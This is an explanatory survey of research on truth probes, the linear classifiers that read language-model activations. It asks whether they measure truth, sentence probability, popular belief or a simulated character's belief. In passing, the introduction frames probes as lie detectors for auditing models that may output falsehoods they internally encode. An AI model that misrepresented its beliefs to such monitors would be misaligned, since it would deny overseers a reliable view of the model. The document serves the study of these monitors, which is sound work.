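# Whether truth probes in language models track truth, popular belief or a simulated character's belief

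## What does a truth probe measure, and what else could it be reading?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the internal numbers of a language model as input and classifies a statement as true or false. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots, which predicts what comes next in a text. Researchers have built truth probes since about 2022, and the better ones sort simple true and false statements almost without error. Researchers disagree about what that success means. On simple statements, the facts, most people's opinions and the beliefs of the speaker the model is imitating nearly always coincide, so a probe that tracked any one of them would achieve the same high accuracy.

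People want truth probes because a model can output a falsehood even when it encodes the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that training a model to imitate human text may teach it to repeat human errors, and that training it to please human raters may teach it errors the raters cannot catch. A probe that recovered the right answer from the model's internal state would help people audit and monitor models. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested several lie detectors and concluded that current ones cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

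### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists, called activations, through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists for earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. In the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the", an example from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), a layer updating the list for "plays" can use "Mike" and "Trout" but not "for" or "the", because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Most probes therefore take their input from the last token of a statement or the full stop after it, the first places where the activations can reflect the whole claim.

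A linear probe turns one such activation into a score:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation at the chosen token and layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the total. The product w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for one with only two. If x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = 0, the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The sigmoid of 2.5 is about 0.92, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

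Training a probe means choosing w and b. For a supervised probe, researchers collect statements that people have labelled true or false, run each one through the model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the true statements score near 1 and the false ones near 0. The language model does not change. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) also uses a simpler method, which sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average for the false ones. Either way, w defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving an activation along that direction raises its score, while moving it at right angles leaves the score unchanged. Researchers call this the truth direction, which assumes that the probe measures truth.

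An unsupervised probe relies on structure in the activations instead of labels. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives confident, opposite scores to "Yes" and "No" as answers to the same question. CCS is appealing because it could in principle work on questions that no human knows the answer to.

The score of 0.92 is the probe's output and should not be mistaken for the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts stocks correctly by reversing the advice of an uncle who is reliably wrong. The forecasts all depend on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions. Likewise, a probe may extract accurate information about truth from activations that the model uses for something else.

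To measure how well a probe separates true from false, most researchers report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5. A value of 0 means the probe ranks every false item above every true one, so it must be picking up something that runs exactly opposite to truth in that dataset.

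One early worry was that training a probe could produce an apparent truth direction even if the model had learned nothing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and training four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the real weights, all four reached 1.0 on the same statements. So the information the probes use comes from the model's training. But a model trained on human text could have learned both what people believe and what is true, and the comparison with a random model can't show which of the two the probes detected.

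### The candidates

At least six properties could produce a high score on a true statement:

- Truth, in the sense of factual correctness. A probe has only the model's activations to go on, so at best it reads the model's own estimate of the facts.
- Probable text. True sentences are often the ones a model would expect to see. The two can come apart, as Marks and Tegmark illustrate: after "The city of Paris is not in", their model rates "France" as the most probable country, and the resulting sentence is false.
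- Popular belief, or how widely people accept the statement.
- The belief of a character, meaning any speaker or believer other than the default assistant that the model describes or plays. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, put such a belief into their prompts with a bare sentence like "Alice thinks it is positive", placed after a film review.
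- Default belief, the answer that the model gives consistently as its ordinary assistant self when it has no reason to lie. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, establish it by putting each question to the assistant five times.
- Compliance with instructions. Developers train chatbots to be honest and to do as they are told, so a true answer is usually an obedient one too. Von Klinski and colleagues separate the two by asking for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and then comparing "(13)", which is correct and disobedient, with "[11]", which is wrong and obedient.

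Truth and default belief are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they differ only where the model is sincerely mistaken. Von Klinski and colleagues discard every question the assistant gets wrong, which suits their aim of testing whether a probe can recover something the model demonstrably knows. But their data therefore can't be used to distinguish a probe that follows the facts from one that follows the assistant's usual answer.

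Levinstein and Herrmann extend this list with "can be easily verified online", "accepted by the scientific community" and several compound properties, such as "true and commonly believed".

### Four kinds of statement

A statement can be true or false, and most people can believe or reject it, which gives four combinations. It is easy to find statements for the two combinations in which truth and popular belief agree. "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is true and nearly everyone believes it, while "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false and nearly everyone rejects it. Both examples come from Marks and Tegmark, and they are typical of the statements researchers use to train and test truth probes.

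Examples for the other two cells are harder to find. "Viruses survive antibiotics" is a truth that many people doubt. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, reported that only 43% of Europeans surveyed in 2016 correctly answered whether antibiotics kill viruses, up from 36% in 2009. The rest answered incorrectly or did not know. "We use only 10% of the brain" is a falsehood that many people believe. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* cites a Brazilian survey in which 59% of participants with college degrees accepted it.

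Now imagine two probes, one that reads truth and one that reads popular belief. The scores below are invented.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Truth-reading probe (invented) | Opinion-reading probe (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Viruses survive antibiotics | Yes | No | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| We use only 10% of the brain | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.80 |
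| The city of Denver is in Vietnam | No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 1 on the first and last rows. On the two middle rows, the truth-reading probe still has an AUROC of 1, but the opinion-reading probe's AUROC falls to 0.

A large test set with only a few contested statements will not show whether a probe reads truth or opinion. Suppose a test has 45 accepted truths, 5 doubted truths, 5 popular falsehoods and 45 rejected falsehoods, with scores like those in the table. Pairing each true statement with each false one gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The opinion-reading probe misranks only the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs that combine a doubted truth with a popular falsehood, so its AUROC is 0.99. A researcher who saw only that figure would have good reason to think the probe had found truth.

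Both middle rows are needed to rule out compound readings. A probe that read "true and commonly believed" would correctly give the claim about the brain a low score and would be wrong only on the antibiotics claim. A probe that read "true or commonly believed" would be wrong only on the brain claim. Popular misconceptions, such as those invited by the well-known question set TruthfulQA, are easier to collect than true claims that are not commonly believed. But a test that added only misconceptions to the usual plain statements could not distinguish a probe that reads "true and commonly believed" from one that reads truth.

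### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Properties other than popular belief can be confused with truth in the same way. Let t(x) = 1 if statement x is true and 0 otherwise, and let c(x) = 1 if x has some rival property and 0 otherwise. If t(x) = c(x) for every statement in a dataset, a probe's accuracy and AUROC on that dataset are the same whether t or c supplies the labels. Adding more statements for which t and c agree would not change this. We can identify what the probe reads only by testing it on statements for which t and c differ.

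Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a familiar failure in image recognition. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may learn to tell grass from sand, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. They think the problem is harder to solve for truth, and their reason seems right. Anyone can photograph a cow on sand, but training or testing a supervised probe requires statements with correct, undisputed labels, and people tend to dispute the labels of statements on which truth and general opinion differ.

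Some of the most popular falsehoods are hard to label with certainty. In *Dispelling the Myth*, 93% of the general public surveyed agreed that individuals learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* found that 90.7% of a sample of university teachers from Ecuador favoured matching teaching to such styles. The claim is popular enough for the third row of the table, but the label "false" is less secure here than it is for Denver and Vietnam, because it rests on research having failed to support an effect, and a defender can always ask for a better study.

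If enough of a dataset's labels follow common belief rather than truth, a probe that detects what is commonly believed will fit them better than a probe that detects truth. For example, one of the standard datasets that Levinstein and Herrmann examined contains the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is commonly taught in school but not clearly true.

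A statement's wording can also affect a probe's output. The obvious way to write a true statement that people doubt is to negate a misconception, as in "Antibiotics do not kill viruses". Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, and five of the six did worse than chance. A probe that failed on the antibiotics sentence might therefore have failed because of the "not", so the table uses a wording without it, in which the viruses survive.

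Training a probe without labels removes the need for undisputed answers, but the probe could still be reading something other than truth. Unsupervised methods such as CCS rely on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1. Many properties other than truth satisfy this rule. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann observe that the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed must also add up to 1.

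Several researchers who build these probes acknowledge that they may be measuring popular belief. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements so they could be confident that their models knew the answers, and they say they did not try to separate truth from what people widely believe. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, kept specific people out of their data to lower the risk of finding those people's beliefs, but acknowledged that commonly held belief was difficult to rule out.

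### A character's belief

The four cells also work with "the character believes it" in place of "widely believed". In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) sorted statements into these cells for historical figures. They compare falsehoods that a person would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics that the same person would have rejected, so that truth stays fixed while the character's belief varies. For example, Charles Darwin would have accepted the false statement "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

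Von Klinski and colleagues instruct a model to play a character who privately holds a false belief, for example Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt adds that the character may or may not say so aloud. Without Nora in the prompt, a probe should score "42" above "13" whether it tracks truth, popular belief or default belief. Adding her should not change that ordering if the probe tracks any of those three, but should reverse it if the probe tracks the character's belief.

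Keeping Nora's belief private helps separate it from compliance with the prompt. If the prompt had told the model to answer as Nora would, compliance would also have favoured 13, and a probe that preferred 13 might have been reading either one. Probability is harder to control for, since merely mentioning that someone believes 7 × 6 = 13 may make "13" a likelier continuation. A probe that still prefers 42 is not following Nora's belief, but it could be reading popular belief instead of truth, because almost everyone knows that seven times six is 42.

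## Do truth directions only register how probable a sentence is?

Language models learn by predicting text, so a truth direction might register only how probable a sentence is. Truth and probability are hard to tell apart on simple facts, because a true sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" is also a probable one. Marks and Tegmark tested whether probability explains truth directions in a study, revised in 2024, that much of the later work on the subject builds on. Their results count against this explanation, although some of their experiments separate truth from probability much better than others.

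They used three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion adjustable weights. They wrote short test statements from fixed templates about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They made further statements by inserting "not" or by joining two claims with "and" or "or". To stop a probe from succeeding on the last word alone, they made each country appear in false statements about as often as in true ones, so a sentence that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other.

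### From a statement to a truth direction

Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark used a procedure called patching to look for the activations that affect the model's verdict on a statement. They gave the model two labelled examples, the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and the words "This statement is:", so that it would continue with TRUE or FALSE. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the claim true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and layer with its counterpart from the Toronto run. If a swap pushed the model towards TRUE, the verdict depended on something in that activation.

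Swaps had a large effect in three places. The activations at the city's name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give. The third place is the last word of the claim and its full stop, which come before the request for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the activations there store whether the claim is true, and they trained their probes on them. The evidence for this location is less consistent in the 70-billion model, which showed the pattern for cities but not for Spanish words.

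Their preferred probe is the simpler, difference-in-means kind described earlier:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x), where θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and the false statements, and x is an activation minus the dataset's overall average. Logistic regression, the more common method, fits the weights to the labels as closely as possible, which can turn the direction away from truth. Suppose truth shifts an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature shifts it by (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often. The unrelated feature cancels out of both averages, so θ = (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. Logistic regression would give weights proportional to (1, −1), which classify these statements better because they remove the unrelated feature from the score, but which no longer point along the truth direction.

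A direction that separates true from false statements about cities might be specific to cities, so transfer to another topic is a more informative test. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets of statements share very little wording, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the result.

The smallest model did worse. In plots of its activations, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared, which may explain the result. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. A feature like "the first number is the bigger one" would produce this pattern, because it is present in true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements.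 Both sets separated along a common direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. So a probe may find something close to truth in a large model but something much more superficial in a small one.

### Controls against probable text

Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of each statement with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to it. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two always rise together, and −1 that one always falls as the other rises. The correlation was +0.85 for the city statements and +0.95 for the Spanish ones, so a probe that measured probability would do very well on either set. Inserting "not" into the statements changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89.

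The Paris example shows why the reversal happens. France is the most probable country with or without the "not", so "The city of Paris is not in France" is more probable than "The city of Paris is not in Japan", although the first is false and the second is true. A probe that measured probability would therefore score the true statement higher in the affirmative pair but lower in the negated pair. Over many such pairs, its AUROC would be near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones.

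Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both plain and negated city statements did better on negated Spanish statements than probes trained on plain ones alone. A linear probe could not do this using only a weighted sum of a sentence's probability and a marker for the word "not", because higher probability would have to raise the score when "not" is absent and lower it when "not" is present. The activations must already contain some other property that stays aligned with truth when a sentence is negated.

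In their other control, they instead trained a probe on probability and tested it on truth. They had a Llama model write passages, which make no particular factual claims, and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained to tell the two endings apart did well on the plain Spanish statements, as the correlation of +0.95 would predict. It did worse than chance on other sets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Von Klinski and colleagues later built a dataset with the same kind of negative correlation to test lie detectors.

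Marks and Tegmark also tried to change which statements the model treated as true by adding θ to the activations of false statements or subtracting it from those of true ones. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model accepts a false statement as confidently as a true one, or rejects a true statement as confidently as a false one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, θ derived from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for making true ones look false. The direction from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

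These figures are good evidence that the model uses information along θ, but weak evidence that the information is about truth rather than probability, because the direction trained on likely and unlikely endings also scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark ran this experiment only on the plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide, and they suggest this may be why the probability direction worked so well. The evidence that truth directions register more than probability therefore comes mainly from the negated statements.

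### Two directions instead of one

Truth probes had already failed on negated statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained small neural networks on affirmative statements to classify activations as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann used probes of this type and concluded from the failures described earlier that the probes had learned some property that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

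Marks and Tegmark's success with mixed training data did not settle why affirmative statements alone were not enough. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They model the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. They estimate both by finding the values that fit the measured activations with the smallest squared error.

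| Statement | τ | p | Predicted activation minus topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The failure on negation follows from the table. A difference-in-means probe trained on the first two rows gets θ = 2(t_G + t_P), which mixes the two directions. On the last two rows, its score for the true statement minus its score for the false one, before the sigmoid, is

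2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two directions. If t_G is longer, the probe also works on negated statements. If t_P is longer, it gets them backwards, and if the lengths are equal, it can't tell them apart. Training on all four rows makes t_P cancel out of the averages, which leaves t_G.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions with one topic left out and tested them on that topic. Classifying by t_G gave high accuracy on both affirmative and negated statements, while classifying by t_P mislabeled nearly every negated statement. A classifier built around t_G reached about 94% accuracy on new topics, but only 75% on statements with "and" or "or", which were absent from its training data. The researchers also removed both directions from the activations and found that true and false statements about cities were still separable.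 Individual topics evidently have their own features that correlate with truth, so high accuracy within one topic is weak evidence of a general truth direction.

The formula doesn't specify what t_P measures. Sentence probability would behave just as t_P does, and so would a feature that Marks and Tegmark call "close association", meaning that Paris and France tend to go together. t_P seems likely to be partly one or both of these. If so, the worry about probability was partly right, because the activations contain something that behaves like probability, and a probe trained on affirmative statements will pick it up along with t_G.

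How much of it the probe picks up depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers t_G became dominant and the plain-statement probes began to work on negated statements too. One would expect this order from the difference in lengths above. Poulis and colleagues argue that Bürger and colleagues, who studied layer 12 of a closely related model, had observed a transitional stage of processing.

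The results also depend on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the problem Levinstein and Herrmann found lay in the language model rather than the probes, because weaker models do not represent truth consistently enough for a probe to find. This is plausible, but they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. They also probed only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched. Some of the apparent differences between models may reflect how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

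### How text prediction could produce a truth direction

If t_G does not measure probability, it is less obvious why a model trained only to predict text would have such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

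Their evidence from real text is suggestive at best. Annotators labelled the factuality of events in 2,913 news articles, and about 2% of the events counted as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered at random. But the labels apply to events, not whole claims, so an accurate report that a planned strike never took place could add a "false" event without containing a false statement.

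The mechanism is clearer in an artificial language that Ravfogel and colleagues designed. Each training example names a subject and its attribute, such as a country and its capital, and then a second subject and attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair can only bet on the correct second attribute with a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first pair knows whether to be confident about the second. With many possible attributes, the check improves the second prediction by an average of

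H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The gain is 1 bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller gain was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true from false examples. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500.

To check a sentence, the model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and compares it with the attribute in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a smaller remainder than if they differ. The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length, which turns this difference in size into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. In the simplified model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse mathematically, no linear probe can separate matches from mismatches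 without the rescaling.

Large models have many more layers and learn from much messier text, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that the mechanism they describe is probably not the only one that produces a truth direction. But they found one of the predicted effects in Llama 3 8B. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct final word by a factor of about 4.5.

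On their account, a model may acquire a truth direction because it helps to predict text, even though the direction may not measure how probable the current sentence is. However, the mechanism compares a claim with whatever the model has memorised, and in the artificial language "true" means the attribute that most often follows each subject in the training data. If real text repeated a misconception more often than the correct answer, the same mechanism would place the misconception on the true side.

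### Unfamiliar wording and harder claims

Probability also affects truth directions in a less direct way. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements without changing what they claim. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged the words in the style of the Star Wars character Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by their perplexity:

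perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one in ten, the sentence's perplexity is 10. Rarer wording gives a higher perplexity.

They trained new probes for each altered dataset, so a poor result could not be blamed on a probe that had seen only unaltered sentences. On the original simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, across four datasets and four model families. It fell about as steeply on questions that the model could answer correctly. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most fragile, which is in tension with Bao and colleagues' finding that stronger models have more consistent truth directions. Perhaps scale helps with negation but not with garbled text.

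A probe can need familiar text in order to work without scoring statements by how familiar they are. The alterations made both true and false statements unfamiliar, so the results don't show that these probes were measuring familiarity. Two further results from Haller and colleagues support this. Translation harmed the probes more than the other changes did, while barely raising perplexity. Negation, which had caused earlier probes to fail, did not harm the non-linear probes once they were retrained on negated statements. I think the separation between true and false is real but shallow, in that it depends on the model recognising the claim as it is worded.

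Claims that take several steps to check are also difficult. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A truth direction for these appeared only in late layers, as it did for arithmetic, and was less stable from layer to layer than the one for simple facts. Bao and colleagues had modest success with open questions. They used a probe trained on simple statements to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted.

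### Why these tests cannot rule out popular belief

The best evidence that truth probes don't only track probability is that some stay accurate when a sentence is negated. But negation can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks popular belief. Nearly everyone accepts that Paris is in France, rejects the claim that it is not, and accepts that it is not in Japan. Popular belief matches the truth in every row of the table above, so both kinds of probe would pass the same tests. The same goes for number comparisons, Spanish vocabulary and statements joined with "and", because people who agree about the parts generally agree about the whole.

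Marks and Tegmark included some less tidy test sets, one of which contains claims that people might well dispute, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." But they kept only the statements from that set that the human labellers agreed were true or agreed were false. The labels therefore record a consensus, and a probe that predicted what people agree on would match them at least as well as one that predicted the facts.

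## Do probes separate truth from falsehoods that many people believe?

Most people get simple facts right, so these facts cannot show whether a probe tracks truth or popular belief. Researchers have therefore tested probes on questions that many people get wrong. The results are evidence against the idea that probes merely favour whatever falsehood is common in text. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that probes track majority opinion, and almost no evidence about whether probes track expert opinion.

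### Why a model might encode popular belief

The popular-belief hypothesis could hold even if models represent the facts accurately. A model learns to predict what people write, and people write what they believe, whether or not it is true. Farquhar and colleagues argue that features for superstitions and for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. A feature for what nearly everyone believes should help even more, since it would apply to almost any text. A probe trained on uncontroversial statements may detect this feature instead of truth if the feature is easier to find.

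Some of the rival properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list are narrower versions of this hypothesis, including "true or asserted in textbooks", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". Probes that tracked these properties would misclassify different statements. A probe that tracked "true or asserted in textbooks" would label most folk myths false, because textbooks don't repeat them, but it would label a textbook's mistakes true. Another property on the list, "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia", has nothing to do with belief, but it is important below.

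Schouten and colleagues studied how earlier sentences change a probe's output, and they consider their results valuable no matter whose the apparent beliefs are. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it would not satisfy someone who wants a probe to catch an error that most people share.

### TruthfulQA

Most tests on misconceptions use *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Lin and colleagues wanted to provoke what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model.

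The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception, which suggests they had learned human errors more thoroughly.

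Lin and colleagues also wrote the true and false reference answers, with a supporting source for each question. They count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though astrologers would accept it. They count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. To check the labels, they asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with 7% of the labels. A second outsider answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. They suspect that some of these disagreements came from the outsiders' mistakes.

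The labels seem good enough. A bigger problem for testing the popular-belief hypothesis is that TruthfulQA only requires *some* people to believe the false answer. Most adults presumably know that a smashed mirror just breaks. Another question asks how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire, and GPT-3's false answer was to invite them in and stake them, which is unlikely to be a majority view. If the true answer is more popular than the false one on a fraction s of the questions, a probe that tracked only majority opinion would choose between the two with accuracy s. The first outsider chose the true answer on 93% of questions, so s could be very high among educated people. TruthfulQA can't be used to calculate s for the general public, because it doesn't record how many people believe each answer.

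A better test set would give the percentage of people surveyed who believe each statement. The surveys of brain myths mentioned earlier do this on a small scale. With enough of these figures, a researcher could check whether a probe's scores for false statements rise with the share of people who believe them. The scores should rise if the probe tracks popular belief but not if it tracks truth. None of the probe studies below included this check.

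### Answers that look true

TruthfulQA has another flaw, which affects every probe trained on it. Its true answers tend to look different from its false ones.

People first noticed the problem in the original multiple-choice version, which pairs one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. Lin and colleagues explained in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that they had written many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another. Several wrong options might therefore say the same thing, and a test-taker who saw all the options together could pick the odd one out. They released a new version with only one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

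That fixed the odd-one-out problem but not the difference in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured six features of each answer in the new version's 790 pairs: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how often it hedges, its length, the average length of its words and how varied they are. A classifier given only these six numbers labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation mattered most, and removing the negation features reduced the AUROC to 0.592. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

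If a question invites a misconception, the correct answer will often begin with "No", so some correlation between truth and denial is unavoidable in TruthfulQA. But a probe could score well by detecting denials and caution, without detecting whether the denials are right.

Namjoo and colleagues also cite Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small language model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret, because many answers can be judged without the question. Anyone who knows about joints can reject "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis". The six-feature classifier doesn't use such knowledge, so its 68.9% is a better measure of how well style alone predicts the correct answer.

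To reduce the leak, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the overall difference in style and refitted the classifier, stopping once its AUROC was no higher than 0.53. They then restored any pairs that did not push it back above 0.53. The classifier's AUROC on the resulting 476 pairs is 0.528, close to chance. These pairs would make a much better test of truth probes, but the studies described below all predate this subset.

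### Probes trained on misconceptions

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained probes directly on TruthfulQA. They ran 5,918 question-answer pairs through Meta's LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. Each layer has many attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. They trained a separate linear probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was 83.3% accurate.

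They report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probe and that of the model's own answers, and take it as a sign that the model has information it doesn't use. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which only has to judge an answer that someone else has written, while the model has to produce one. TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so always guessing "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The probe also had thousands of examples from which to learn what TruthfulQA's true answers look like.

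Li and colleagues then used the truth directions to change the model's behaviour. As the model generated each token, they altered the output of selected heads:

new output = old output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along θ (their standard deviation), and α sets the strength of the push. They compared several ways of choosing θ, tuning α separately for each:

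| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | Truthful generated answers | Correct multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Random | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| CCS | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| Weights of the trained probe | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Difference in means | 45.1% | 28.8% |

Pushing the model along a random direction did almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model. The best direction raised the share of truthful generated answers by 13.5 points but the multiple-choice score by only 3.1. Lin and colleagues wrote the multiple-choice answers, and the model ranks them by the probability it assigns to each. If the push had mainly made true claims more probable than misconceptions, the multiple-choice score should have risen more. A change in how the model answers could explain the difference, because it would affect generated answers most.

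As Li and colleagues increased α, the strength of the intervention, the model more often replied "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. With Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to hold conversations, the intervention raised truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, while informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Caution seems to be part of what the direction encodes, but it cannot account for the whole improvement, because the combined score for being truthful and informative also rose, from 51.5% to 74.0%.

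Without further tuning, the direction also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a broad exam). A direction that encoded only the style of TruthfulQA answers would be less likely to help on all three. But these benchmarks don't target misconceptions, so the gains don't help to show whether the direction tracks truth or popular belief.

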